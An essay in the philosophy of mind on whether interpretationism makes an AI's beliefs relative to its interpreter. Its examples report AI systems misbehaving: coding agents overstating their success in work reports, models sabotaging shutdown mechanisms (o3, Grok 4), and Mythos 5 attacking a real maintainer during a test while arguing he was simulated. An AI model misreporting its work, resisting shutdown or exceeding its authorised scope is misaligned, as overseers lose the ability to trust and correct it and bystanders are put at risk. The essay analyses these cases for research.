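# The relativism objection to interpretationism when interpreters of an AI disagree

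## What interpretationism says about belief

Interpretationism is a family of views in the philosophy of mind on which a system has a belief just in case the best interpretation of the system includes that belief. An interpretation is a complete assignment of beliefs and desires to the system and, if it uses language, of meanings to its words. Donald Davidson, Daniel Dennett and David Lewis developed the classic versions in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly with human beings in mind. Philosophers now apply the view to large language models, which renews an old objection. Two competent people can study the same model and reach incompatible accounts of what it believes. If neither account is better than the other, and the best account determines what the model believes, then what it believes seems to be relative to the interpreter.

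Belief and desire are what philosophers call propositional attitudes, meaning attitudes toward a proposition, which is something that can be true or false. One person may believe that it is hot outside, another may want it to be hot outside, and a third may think it 50 per cent likely. The proposition is the same each time, but the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that these attitudes play very different parts in explaining what people do. The difference matters for machines too, because an AI system that believes a war has broken out is in a very different state from one that has the outbreak of war as its goal.

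### Davidson, Dennett and Lewis

Davidson's 1973 article "Radical Interpretation" gave the project its name. His interpreter starts with no knowledge of the speaker's language or mind and has only behaviour as evidence. One example of such evidence, from Alex Byrne's *Interpretivism*, is that the speaker says "es regnet" when it is raining.

That evidence leaves the interpreter with two unknowns, because whether a speaker will assert a sentence depends on both what the sentence means and what the speaker believes. Someone who says "es regnet" in the rain may mean that it is raining and be right, or may mean that the sun is out and be mistaken. Davidson's solution is the principle of charity, under which the interpreter treats the speaker as largely rational and largely right. Once she assumes that most of the speaker's beliefs are true, she can work out what the sentences mean, and then allow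 for errors that are easy to explain. However, Byrne notes that Davidson officially lets the interpreter start out knowing which sentences the speaker holds true, and holding a sentence true is already a state of mind.

The principle of charity also has stronger and weaker versions. Simon Blackburn, whom Byrne cites, uses "charity" only for the rule "maximise truth" and contrasts it with a "principle of humanity", roughly "maximise intelligibility". The two rules can favor different interpretations. Suppose a language model learned from text that stops in a certain year, and it names as prime minister someone who has since left office. An interpreter who maximizes truth has some reason to look for another reading of the answer, while one who maximizes intelligibility can attribute the false belief, since the mistake is expected given the model's training text.

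In a 1971 paper, Dennett considered a computer that plays chess and distinguished three strategies, or "stances", for predicting its moves. In the physical stance, one works from the machine's physical make-up, and in the design stance, from how its makers designed it to function. Both are hopeless in practice because the machine is too complicated. The strategy that works is the intentional stance, in which one treats the machine as an opponent that wants to win and can see what is happening on the board, and asks what such an opponent would do. Byrne finds hints in the 1971 paper that describing the machine this way is merely convenient and, strictly speaking, false. But by 1979 Dennett held that all there is to believing a proposition is being a system for which it "occurs as a belief in the best (most predictive) interpretation". He later argued that the regularities the stance picks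 out are real patterns in behaviour.

Lewis, replying to Davidson in 1974, imagined a man, Karl, about whom we know everything physical but nothing yet about his mind or language. The problem is to use the physical facts to "solve for the rest", meaning his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. A solution would state, in both Karl's language and ours, how strongly he believes or desires each thing at each time. Unlike Davidson, Lewis counts whatever is going on inside Karl's head as evidence.

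Lewis's problem remains a thought experiment in the case of humans, because nobody has a complete physical description of one, but it is much closer to a real task in the case of AI. Chalmers observes that researchers can have nearly complete knowledge of the computational facts about a neural network: its structure, weights (the numbers that training adjusts), activity at each moment, inputs and outputs. He calls getting from these facts to beliefs and desires "computational interpretation", and says that nobody has anything close to a complete theory of how to do it. So interpreters of an AI model can share nearly all of the evidence and still lack an agreed method for using it.

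Interpreters may also lack a shared standard for judging interpretations. Dennett's standard is predictive success and Davidson's is charity, and the most predictive interpretation need not be the most charitable.

### Finding out and making it so

An interpreter can play an epistemic or a constitutive role in a theory of belief. In the epistemic role, she discovers beliefs that the system has anyway, much as a surveyor locates an existing boundary between two farms. In the constitutive role, the system has a belief because the best interpretation includes it, much as a boundary can exist because a court drew it.

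Almost anyone can accept the epistemic role. Someone who thinks beliefs are structures stored in the head still needs interpreters to find them, and if two interpreters contradict each other about such a structure, at least one is mistaken. Their disagreement is an ordinary problem about evidence. The constitutive role, by contrast, invites relativism. If the best interpretation determines what a system believes, and two incompatible interpretations are equally good, no further fact about the system's beliefs could show that one of them is wrong.

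In a passage that Byrne quotes, Lewis wrote that he was asking "how do the facts determine these facts?", not trying to find out about Karl. On this formulation, the interpreter is only a way to dramatize the question. The physical facts determine what Karl believes, together with the standard of interpretation, the rule by which one interpretation counts as better than another. Davidson's wording gives the interpreter a larger role. He wrote in 1986 that what a fully informed interpreter could know about a speaker's meanings is all there is to learn, and that "the same goes for what the speaker believes".

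Neither version implies that a system believes whatever somebody takes it to believe. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) give the example of an ancient animist who may have thought that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground. The animist was wrong because that explanation is a poor one. They make the same point about ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. Even if ELIZA fooled someone for an hour, a description of it as a lookup table would predict its behaviour, including its blunders, better than any account of its beliefs. Disagreement between interpreters therefore threatens interpretationism only if their interpretations are both good, and equally good.

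### The names of the view

Authors use "interpretationism" and "interpretivism" in conflicting ways. In 1979 Dennett used "interpretationism" for a position he rejected, on which asking whether somebody holds a certain belief is like asking whether they are stylish, talented or immoral. People with different tastes and standards answer such questions differently, and Byrne reports that Dennett took the position to involve some sort of relativism. Dennett himself is now usually called an interpretationist, and recent writers on AI, including Goldstein and Levinstein in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), list him as a prominent one.

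Byrne took the term "interpretivism" from Mark Johnston and used it narrowly, for the view that, a priori, a subject believes something if and only if a suitably informed ideal interpreter would attribute that belief. William Child discussed a similar view under the name "interpretationism". Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore used "interpretivism" for the claim that ascribing content involves an element of interpretation, an idea Byrne considers too obscure to deserve a name.

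The simplest course is to use "interpretationism" for the whole family, without implying relativism, and "Byrne's interpretivism" for the narrow thesis. Both terms are needed to classify Lewis. Byrne denies that Lewis is an interpretivist, which is correct by Byrne's definition because Lewis's problem doesn't depend on what an interpreter would judge. But Lewis still belongs to the family, because he holds that Karl believes whatever the best solution assigns to him.

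### Why the view suits language models

Representationalists such as Fodor and Fred Dretske hold that to believe something, a system needs an internal state that represents it and plays the right causal role. Some philosophers also require consciousness. Interpretationists can do without either condition, for reasons that long predate chatbots. Lederman and Mahowald point out that ancient people correctly attributed beliefs to one another while holding false theories of human biology, and that aliens with quite different insides could plausibly have beliefs too.

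An interpretationist may still allow some inner facts to rule out belief. Christopher Peacocke imagined a human body without a brain, controlled by a computer on Mars that stores a vast list of what a typical person would do in every situation. Peacocke thought such a body has no beliefs. Byrne doubts this, but says an interpretationist who agrees with Peacocke can tell the interpreter about the computer.

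For language models, Lederman and Mahowald give the most usable account of what "best" might mean. They hold that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. They judge an explanation by its accuracy, its power (whether it yields predictions across many independently specifiable circumstances) and its tractability (how easily the predictions can be derived). The hypothesis that an apple falls because it wants to is easy to reason with but has no power, since nothing independent fixes when the apple "wants" to fall. Explaining a friend's behaviour by a desire for coffee gives less exact predictions than atomic physics would, but anyone can derive them.

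In their AI example, a model reads that Lu is a professor of French history. When asked about Lu, it answers that Lu is human, does research, holds office hours and reads French. An explanation based on training data and learned weights would be correct but nearly impossible to use. It is far easier to say that the model believes Lu is a professor of French history and has some general beliefs about such people. Attributing beliefs can help even when the model makes some things up. If it asserts without evidence that Lu teaches at Harvard, attributing that belief to it helps predict that it will also put Lu's office in Cambridge. If its answers about everything were wildly inconsistent, attributing the belief would not help predict anything, and interpretationists would withdraw the attribution.

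Lederman and Mahowald also argue from invented names. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for the person and then state true facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who joined the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction, and who was plainly Robespierre. The training data contained no use of that name for Robespierre, so the name cannot have inherited its reference from earlier human uses. On a standard theory, whoever introduces a name must intend to refer to something with it. Lederman and Mahowald take this as some evidence that language models have intentions, but they do not assert that interpretationism is true.

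Tractability, one of their criteria, means ease of use, which depends on the user. An engineer with good tools for reading a model's internal activity may easily make predictions that a customer could never make. The authors expect that better tools won't undermine the case for beliefs, much as neuroscience doesn't undermine the case for human beliefs, and they may be right. Even so, a standard that includes tractability already refers to somebody for whom the explanation is tractable.

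Goldstein and Levinstein are more doubtful about the verdict for current systems. They say that interpretationists attribute desires and beliefs together. A system's desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are the views that would have to be true for those actions to succeed. Coding agents fit that description naturally, since they break a large task into parts, write code, run tests and try again when a plan fails. One reason for doubt is that users set the agents' goals. Another is that the agents Goldstein and Levinstein describe start each session with no memory of the last, although this is less true of products that keep notes between sessions. Training may also have produced a patchwork of dispositions with no single set of goals behind them.

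They think the most serious threat is instability, because a small change in the wording of a question can greatly change a model's behaviour. They sketch two replies without choosing between them. Perhaps each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. Or perhaps one agent with a steady goal, such as pleasing the user, runs through all the conversations and does not always say what it believes. These replies are rival interpretations of the same outputs. If a model gives conflicting answers in two sessions, the first reply allows that it may be sincere in both, while the second implies that at least one of the answers may be a lie.

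Other philosophers are bolder. According to *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever start from the everyday observation that chatbots answer questions. They argue that nobody can accept this while denying that chatbots have the beliefs and intentions that answering presupposes.

### Quasi-beliefs

Most philosophers do not accept that the right sort of behaviour is enough for belief, but Chalmers has proposed a way to use the interpretationist's tools without settling that dispute. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he describes the models as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system quasi-believes something if one can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer, "according to an appropriate interpretation scheme" (quoted in Congdon 2025, *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*). Chalmers calls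 the proposal quasi-interpretivism, using "interpretivism" and "interpretationism" for the same view. He defines quasi-belief as that view defines belief, but he is only stipulating what a new word means and offers no theory of belief.

Quasi-beliefs may or may not be genuine beliefs, and Chalmers admits that a system can easily have them. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that the flat has a certain layout. Congdon objects that the notion applies too easily to be of much help, since even ELIZA could be said to quasi-desire to know more about the person typing, and since a prompt to play a villain can reverse a model's quasi-beliefs at once. The objection about ELIZA depends on which interpretation scheme counts as appropriate, and ELIZA would fail by Lederman and Mahowald's criteria. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) takes Chalmers's neutrality about whether quasi-beliefs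 are genuine as a reason to examine a system's underlying organisation. Developers train language models to reproduce the patterns of human conversation, which is a competing explanation of why the models behave like believers.

The relativism objection applies to quasi-belief as well. If two schemes are both appropriate and give conflicting results, a model quasi-believes something under one and not under the other. Chalmers could accept this and define quasi-belief relative to a scheme, as we specify Celsius when giving a temperature. He would lose very little, because nobody had views about quasi-belief before he introduced it. This response is harder for an interpretationist about belief proper, because people ordinarily suppose that whether someone believes something does not depend on who is asking. A theory of belief has to respect that supposition or explain why it is wrong.

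## The argument from disagreement to relativism

Suppose a developer asks a coding model to repair a program and run its tests. Two tests fail, but the model reports that all of them passed. On one interpretation, L (for "lie"), the model believes the two tests failed and says otherwise. On the other, M (for "mistake"), it believes they passed. The developer has a practical reason to care which is right, because dishonesty and carelessness call for different remedies.

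In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 work reports from real coding sessions. They found that 37 per cent contained at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or did not support. They also studied 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them, and 69 per cent of these overstated the agent's success. In one case an agent said it had fixed a database error when its routine was discarding every command it should have run. Yang and colleagues judged claims against the records, regardless of what the agent believed, so they did not separate lies from mistakes.

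### The argument in six steps

Two competent interpreters could easily disagree about such a case. The relativism objection starts from that possibility:

1. A system believes something just in case the best interpretation of it includes that belief.
2. Which interpretation is best depends on the evidence, on background knowledge and on the standard of interpretation.
3. Competent interpreters differ in these three respects.
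4. As a result, the best interpretations they reach can be incompatible.
5. None of these interpretations is privileged over the others.
6. So what the system believes is relative to the interpreter.

Step 1 is interpretationism, whose classic defenders did not expect it to lead to step 6. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, called belief "a perfectly objective phenomenon", although he thought people could discern it only by adopting his predictive strategy.

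Relativism about belief would offend common sense, and it would also threaten the explanation of belief. Interpreters have beliefs too, and if those beliefs are relative to further interpreters, it is hard to see where the explanation could start. *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* (Ball 2022) quotes the philosopher Robert Williams, who warned of "a morass of circularities".

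There are several places to resist the argument.

| If it is true that… | …then the argument fails at |
|---|---|
| equally good interpretations leave a belief indeterminate, not relative | the move from step 5 to step 6 |
| the interpretations differ only as Celsius and Fahrenheit do | step 4, because they are compatible |
| an interpretation is better when its contents mark real similarities | step 5, because this breaks the tie |
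| ideally informed interpreters would converge | step 4, at least for interpreters who know enough |
| an ideal interpreter's verdict fixes the facts | step 5, because that verdict is privileged |
| the physical facts fix belief without any interpreter | step 2, because nobody's background knowledge matters |
| beliefs are objective patterns in behaviour | step 5, because some interpretations fit the patterns better |

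The remaining option is to accept the conclusion, as Curry (2020) does in *Interpretivism and norms*. He thinks it is less radical than it sounds.

### What relativism would mean here

Philosophers use "relativism" in many ways, but the definition that best fits the objection comes from Boghossian's *What is Relativism?* A relativist about some subject claims to have discovered that its truths "involve an unexpected relation to a parameter". Boghossian's model is Galileo's discovery that things move only relative to a frame of reference. The same thing may be moving relative to one frame and at rest relative to another, and no frame is more correct than the rest. Boghossian includes that last condition because, without it, someone who insisted on measuring all motion from the centre of the Earth would count as a relativist.

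For belief, the parameter is the interpreter, and step 5 is the condition that no value of the parameter is more correct than another. So an interpretationist can tie belief to an interpreter's judgements without being a relativist, as long as one interpreter is privileged. Byrne makes the same point with a moral example. If a thing is good if and only if an ideally impartial observer would judge it good, then someone from a different society who disagrees with that observer is mistaken.

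The relation also has to be unexpected. Anyone who uses the phrase "to the left of" knows that it needs a point of reference, but before Einstein, nobody who stated an object's mass meant its mass relative to a frame. Boghossian concludes that relativism corrects our view of the facts, not of what our sentences mean. On this view, plain statements about motion are strictly untrue, and we should replace them with statements that mention a frame. Treating belief the same way would be drastic, because "The model believes that the tests passed" and "Anna believes that the shop is open" would both be untrue, and only versions that mention an interpreter could be true.

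John MacFarlane means something different by relativism, which he explains in *Relativism* (2011) by distinguishing the context in which someone uses a sentence from the context in which someone assesses it. Joe, who loves Vegemite, says that his sandwich is tasty, and Sasha, who hates it, disagrees. On one theory, Joe's tastes determine whether his remark is accurate, but on MacFarlane's, the tastes of whoever is assessing it do, so the remark is accurate as assessed by Joe and inaccurate as assessed by Sasha. MacFarlane calls an expression that works like this "assessment-sensitive". On this view, if Joe stops liking Vegemite, he should also take back what he said.

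Suppose that one interpreter accepts L, another accepts M, and neither is privileged. On Boghossian's definition, the model believes that the tests failed relative to one of them and that they passed relative to the other, and both interpreters can accept that whole statement. If "believes" were assessment-sensitive, the claim that the model lied would itself be true as assessed by one and false as assessed by the other. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology and Relativism*, MacFarlane doesn't count Boghossian's relativist as a genuine one, because statements that spell out the relation can be true absolutely.

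The objection to interpretationism needs only Boghossian's kind of relativism. It concerns what makes attributions of belief true, and it doesn't imply that speakers must retract old attributions when their outlook changes. Curry likewise classifies his own view as relativism in Boghossian's sense, not MacFarlane's.

### Interpreters with different information

The three differences in step 3 do not support relativism equally. Differences in evidence are the easiest to remove. A customer may see only the model's final report, while an engineer also sees the log and the activity inside the network, but the engineer can show the customer everything. Interpreters who have read the same transcript can still disagree because they differ in background knowledge, meaning what they knew or assumed before looking at the evidence.

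Suppose two such people, A and B, read the transcript. The model's summary leaves out the test count it usually gives, which is slightly more likely if it is hiding something. Both interpreters treat L and M as the only possibilities, and put the probability of this transcript at 0.5 if L is true and 0.4 if M is true. They differ in the probability they gave L before reading it. A knows that training rewarded the model for reporting success, and gave L 0.6. B knows nothing about the training but knows that the test software cut the log short, so the model may never have seen the failures, and gave L only 0.2.

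The interpreters use Bayes's rule to update. Each multiplies the prior probability of an interpretation by the probability of the transcript given that interpretation, then divides by the sum of these products for both interpretations.

| Interpreter | Prior for L | L: prior × 0.5 | M: prior × 0.4 | Posterior for L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.30 / 0.46 ≈ 0.65 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.10 / 0.42 ≈ 0.24 |

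A concludes that the model probably lied (L), and B that it probably made a mistake (M). Neither has reasoned badly. The transcript multiplies the odds on L by 1.25 for both of them, but A started with odds of 3 to 2 in favour of L and B with odds of 4 to 1 against it. B would favour L only if the transcript were more than four times as likely on L as on M. A would favour M only if the transcript were less than two-thirds as likely on L as on M.

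Both pieces of background knowledge are realistic. Yang and colleagues warn that an evaluator who gives credit for claimed success without checking the records rewards the report rather than the work, and that training on such feedback may reinforce the habit of claiming success. They cite Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model that simulated an agent's environment learned to add assurances of success to its output, which raised its scores from judges but not its accuracy. *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception by AI agents, includes a rule similar to B's point. It instructs judges to count a failed hidden test toward a finding of deception only if the agent could see relevant evidence, such as a failure or a required check that it had not run.

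Dennett's rules for attributing beliefs help explain why these facts matter. An interpreter should credit a system with the truths that are relevant to its interests and available from its experience. If the part of the log that the model received included the failures, this rule favours L. A false belief needs a special history to explain it, and a log that stopped before the failures would provide one for M. A's information bears on the model's desires, because it suggests why a model that knew about the failures might hide them.

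Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing two often lets one predict the third. Observers of animals can usually assume that an animal is hungry or afraid and infer its beliefs from its actions. With language models, both the goals and the beliefs are uncertain. This leaves attribution "very underdetermined", so interpreters badly need more information about one or the other.

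### Pooling what the interpreters know

A and B may be able to settle their dispute by talking. Once A hears about the log, they can both check where it was cut off. If the failures came after the cut, the model never received them, and both interpreters should give L a very low probability whatever the training rewarded. If the failures came before the cut, the model received them and also had a motive to hide them. Both interpreters might then give L a prior probability of 0.9 and a posterior of about 0.92.

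In either case, the original dispute came from ordinary ignorance. A and B might then disagree about how often this sort of training makes models lie, but further experiments could help with that too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relativism* notes that diversity of opinion does not by itself lead to relativism, and a dispute that more information would end is a clear example.

An objector could reply that real interpreters never have all the facts, so the best interpretation is always the best one given what a particular person knows. But this gives the wrong account of learning. Suppose B sees the full log and switches to L. B would naturally say that the earlier verdict was wrong. On the proposed view, it was right relative to what B knew then, and B's new verdict is merely right relative to what B knows now.

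Interpretationists have usually meant more than this by "best". Davidson wrote of a fully informed interpreter, and Ball argues that once an interpreter may use background knowledge, there is no principled limit on which facts are relevant. People cannot see ultraviolet light, but someone interpreting a creature with eyes like a bee's should use what we know about it from optics. By the same reasoning, the best interpretation of the coding model takes both its training and its log into account. A and B were each estimating that interpretation from part of this evidence. This is also the natural way to read their probabilities, since giving L a probability of 0.65 treats L as something that may turn out to be true or false.

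### Interpreters who share every fact

Two hypothetical interpreters, C and D, know everything relevant about the model. The model received the part of the log that recorded the failures. When asked directly which tests failed, it names both. But when it plans further work, it builds on the repaired code as though the code were sound, even when no reward depends on doing so. D judges what a system believes by its answers to direct questions and so accepts L, while C judges by what the system relies on when it acts and so accepts M. They expect the same behaviour from the model in every situation, so no log or experiment could settle their dispute. They differ in their standard of interpretation, and only this sort of dispute supports relativism.

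The objection needs two standards for belief that interpretationism itself permits, as it seems to permit C's and D's. Some disagreements among AI researchers about what counts as believing don't meet this requirement. Smith and colleagues, for example, adopt Dennett's predictive standard and contrast it with representationalism. People who hold these two views could agree on everything that happens inside a model and still disagree about whether it believes that the tests failed. But a representationalist rejects step 1, and an interpretationist can reply that representationalists are wrong about what belief is.

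Human examples in which all the facts are shared are surprisingly hard to find. In *True Relativism, Interpretation and Our Reasons for Action*, Barry C. Smith (2005) proposed Werner Heisenberg's visit to Niels Bohr in occupied Copenhagen in 1941 as one. Heisenberg, who was working for the Nazis, may have wanted to learn what the Allies knew about nuclear fission, or he may have had a more innocent and rather naive purpose. Barry Smith reads Michael Frayn's play *Copenhagen* as offering rival accounts that fit Heisenberg's behaviour and Davidson's principles equally well. Neither side has made a mistake, and he suggests that relativism about truth may be the only option left to a follower of Davidson.

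However, Barry Smith also describes a realist diagnosis, on which something definite moved Heisenberg to go, but interpretation alone cannot discover it. The example does little to rule this out. Both sides agree on what wanting the Allies' secrets would be but disagree about whether Heisenberg wanted them, so they seem to lack evidence. An interpretationist who follows Lewis could hope to find the missing evidence in facts about Heisenberg's brain. Chalmers observes that programmes like Lewis's, which draw on physical facts, have gradually replaced those that rely on behaviour alone.

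### The priest and the deacon

Curry gives a better example, in which a priest and a deacon at a small Catholic church discuss how to counsel a parishioner. She has said at Bible study that she is "not so sure about the whole Easter thing", but she comes to mass every Sunday and professes her faith in the Creed. The deacon takes her remark at face value and concludes that she disbelieves in the resurrection. The priest concludes that she believes in the resurrection, because he treats thoughtful participation in the life of the Church as the surest sign of belief. Curry stipulates that the two men agree about everything she is disposed to think, feel and do. Their disagreement still matters in practice, because the deacon wants to persuade her that the resurrection happened, while the priest wants to strengthen a belief he thinks she already has.

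No further fact about the parishioner would settle this, so the argument depends on whether either standard is privileged. According to Curry, three interpretationists would say that one is. Davidson's principle of charity would select a single interpretation, so if the priest and the deacon really disagree, at least one of them is wrong. Dennett's test of predictive success would usually do the same, though he allows that two interpretations could predict equally well in the long run. Bruno Mölder appeals to the way ordinary members of a community attribute beliefs.

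These answers conflict, which gives the objection some support. Mölder's answer also raises the question of which community matters. Curry asks whether it is the congregation, the diocese or Western culture, and for a coding model one could ask whether it is the engineers or the customers. Curry argues that no single standard is built into the practice of attributing beliefs, because people attribute beliefs to predict, explain, judge and regulate behaviour. A standard that suits one of these purposes may not suit the others.

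The evidence that real people use different standards is less clear-cut than the case in the parable. Curry cites the philosopher Shannon Spaulding, who argues that reasonable people with the same evidence often disagree profoundly about what others are thinking. But Spaulding also says that people with different goals take in different information, so some of these disputes may be more like A and B's. Curry expects open conflicts to be unusual, because people learn to think of belief in similar ways through upbringing and social pressure. People have had much less practice attributing beliefs to language models, so conflicts over standards may well be more common there.

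Disputes about standards have led people to relativism before. Galileo argued from what he saw through his telescope and Cardinal Bellarmine from Scripture, and neither accepted the other's view of what counted as evidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out an argument that, without a neutral standard, such a dispute cannot be resolved except relative to a particular standard. The argument is unconvincing for astronomy, because the Earth goes round the Sun whatever standard people accept. It threatens interpretationism more seriously, because interpretationists hold that the standard helps determine what the facts about belief are.

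Even so, the parable does not establish step 5. Curry first says only that it is not obvious that either man is mistaken, and then argues from the variety of purposes that belief attribution serves. An interpretationist can accept that variety and still hold that one purpose, such as prediction, determines what a person believes. It is also unclear how much the two men disagree. Curry allows that if they described this parishioner in detail, they might agree that she has a sceptical but reverent attitude to the resurrection. Perhaps they would then differ only in how they use the word "belief".

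If the objection succeeds, it supports a narrower conclusion than step 6. If C and another interpreter share all the facts and the same standard but reach incompatible verdicts, at least one of them has misapplied the standard, unless the standard allows a tie. The model's beliefs would therefore be relative to a standard, and relative to a person only through the standard that person uses. This also eases Williams's worry about circularity, since one can state a standard such as predictive success without first working out what any interpreter believes.

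## Recorded disagreements about the same AI model

In 2025 and 2026, researchers published several conflicting accounts of what particular AI models believed or wanted. These conflicts support the relativist only if they persist once both sides have the same facts, so it matters what each side knew and whether further experiments brought them closer together.

### Models that resist shutdown

In 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, had models solve a series of maths problems in a simulated computer environment. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown mechanism and carried on, sometimes even when the researchers had told it in advance to allow the shutdown. Either a desire to stay switched on or a desire to finish the maths could explain this.

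Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* argues that the models were trying to finish the maths tasks. The company's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, thought the models had received two conflicting instructions and could not tell which took priority. The team built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each of five conditions.

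| What the researchers told Gemini | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and you must comply | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes precedence over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and you will be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |
| Shut down after you have submitted your answers | 100% |

The 7 per cent figure overstates Gemini's defiance because the team counted anything other than an immediate request for the next problem as a failure to comply, including saving work or submitting answers early. Palisade counted only successful sabotage. The team also read the reasoning Gemini wrote before acting. Whenever Gemini failed to comply in the second condition, it wrote that it needed to complete its task or at least save its progress. In 89 per cent of those failures, it also wondered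 whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. The clarified instructions also worked on o3 and o4-mini, which showed no resistance in 500 runs each.

The team designed the threat of replacement to provoke any survival instinct, so it should be the most informative condition. However, a model that wanted to survive would also comply if it thought the threat was fake, and Gemini often suspected a trick. Thorstad (2026), by contrast, in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, treats the news about the newer model in this condition as a reason for the shutdown request, and people are usually more willing to comply when given a reason. If the runs are independent, a thousand without a failure are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent.

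Palisade published a follow-up while the DeepMind team was writing, which found that clearer instructions reduced resistance to shutdown but did not always end it. Thorstad gives later figures from Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade, who tested thirteen models. The three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut this to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 2 per cent of runs when the instruction said that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

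The DeepMind team tried Palisade's clarified prompts in their own environment and found them less effective than the team's prompts, which also told the model exactly how to comply. They concluded that models are very sensitive to wording, which makes the environment a poor place to look for a survival drive. That seems right for the models they tested, but they did not test Grok 4, which showed most of the remaining resistance.

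By this stage the two groups hardly disagreed. The DeepMind team called the two sets of results largely consistent and allowed that a mild preference for self-preservation might exist. Thorstad reports that Schlatter and colleagues concluded that resistance may arise in some leading systems and be hard to eliminate. This conclusion concerns behaviour and is compatible with different motives.

There was a sharper disagreement in the comments on the DeepMind post. One critic accepted all the data but rejected "ambiguity" as the best explanation. The critic thought the model recognises that avoiding shutdown helps with many goals, but gives this less weight than an explicit instruction. AI researchers use the term "instrumental convergence" for the general idea that very different goals make the same intermediate steps worthwhile. A defender of the DeepMind reading replied that a model may avoid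 shutdown because it has a particular task to finish, or because training has given it a standing tendency to preserve itself. The defender thought the task explained everything in this case. The critic answered that reasoning from a task to self-preservation was itself the worry, since an agent can repeat it for every new task.

These two people attribute much the same state to the model, which is that it wanted to avoid shutdown so that it could finish the maths. Their explanations are also compatible, because unclear instructions explain why the model put the maths first, and instrumental reasoning explains why this led to sabotage. They disagree about whether the episode is evidence of how models will behave elsewhere, a question that further experiments could help answer.

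A later University of California study of shutdown, reported by Fortune (2026), examined models that acted to preserve other models. The researchers suggested that the models might be reproducing human protectiveness learned from their training data, or might have a general aversion to harming other agents or something like solidarity with other AI systems. At least some of these rival motives would lead to different behavior. A model with a general aversion to harm should protect people as readily as it protects other models, but one motivated by solidarity with AI systems might not.

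### The Mythos 5 incident

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing models' hacking abilities by asking them to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The models had access to the real internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a software maintainer who had nothing to do with the exercise. AISI says the incident caused no real-world harm, and The Record quotes AISI's admission that the institute's design choices had "to some degree" enabled what happened.

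During the attack, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as though the designers of the exercise had invented them. It may have been mistaken or making an excuse. AISI could not tell which at first, and Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes its researchers as unsure "to what extent it believed it was in a fictional test scenario".

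In October, AISI published a much fuller analysis, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). Agents on long tasks work from summaries of what they have done so far, so the researchers took a summary from just before a key step in the attack and added up to 16 corrections indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. In some runs they let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet. In others they stopped the run and asked the model about the maintainer.

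After about four corrections, Mythos 5 usually said that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but its conduct did not change. With all 16 corrections in place, it continued attacking, or preparing to attack, in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 engaged in a form of motivated reasoning. They listed 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The most common was that the maintainer's project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, though one would expect the same of a human programmer who uses such an assistant. Mythos 5 gave these bad arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability does not explain them. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers saw favoured the conclusion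 that allowed the model to continue its task. They suggest that training may have rewarded such reasoning because it helps models complete tasks, but they lacked the information about training needed to confirm this.

Anthropic published its own account, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day. It covers the 43 runs that involved Mythos 5, nine of which included unsanctioned actions. The two organisations shared their findings, and a few researchers at each could read the complete transcripts, which may be one reason they agree on so much. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic's analysis of other, similar incidents also found that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards saying its targets were simulated.

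Anthropic and AISI differ about why newer models behave better. In AISI's wider test, which used 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 attempted the final stage of an attack on an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, compared with 0.3 per cent for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and zero for Claude Opus 5.5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks improved alignment training may have contributed, while AISI cannot rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised a test. The possibility of an alignment test came up in only 2 per cent of Mythos 5's runs, and much more often in those of the newer Anthropic models.

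In terms of beliefs and desires, either the newer models want different things or they believe different things about their situation. The two positions are cautious enough that both could be correct. Better evidence should help to distinguish them, especially evidence from scenarios that the newer models don't recognise as tests. Background knowledge about training, which Anthropic has and AISI lacks, should also help. AISI has also arranged for METR, an independent evaluation group, to review the transcripts.

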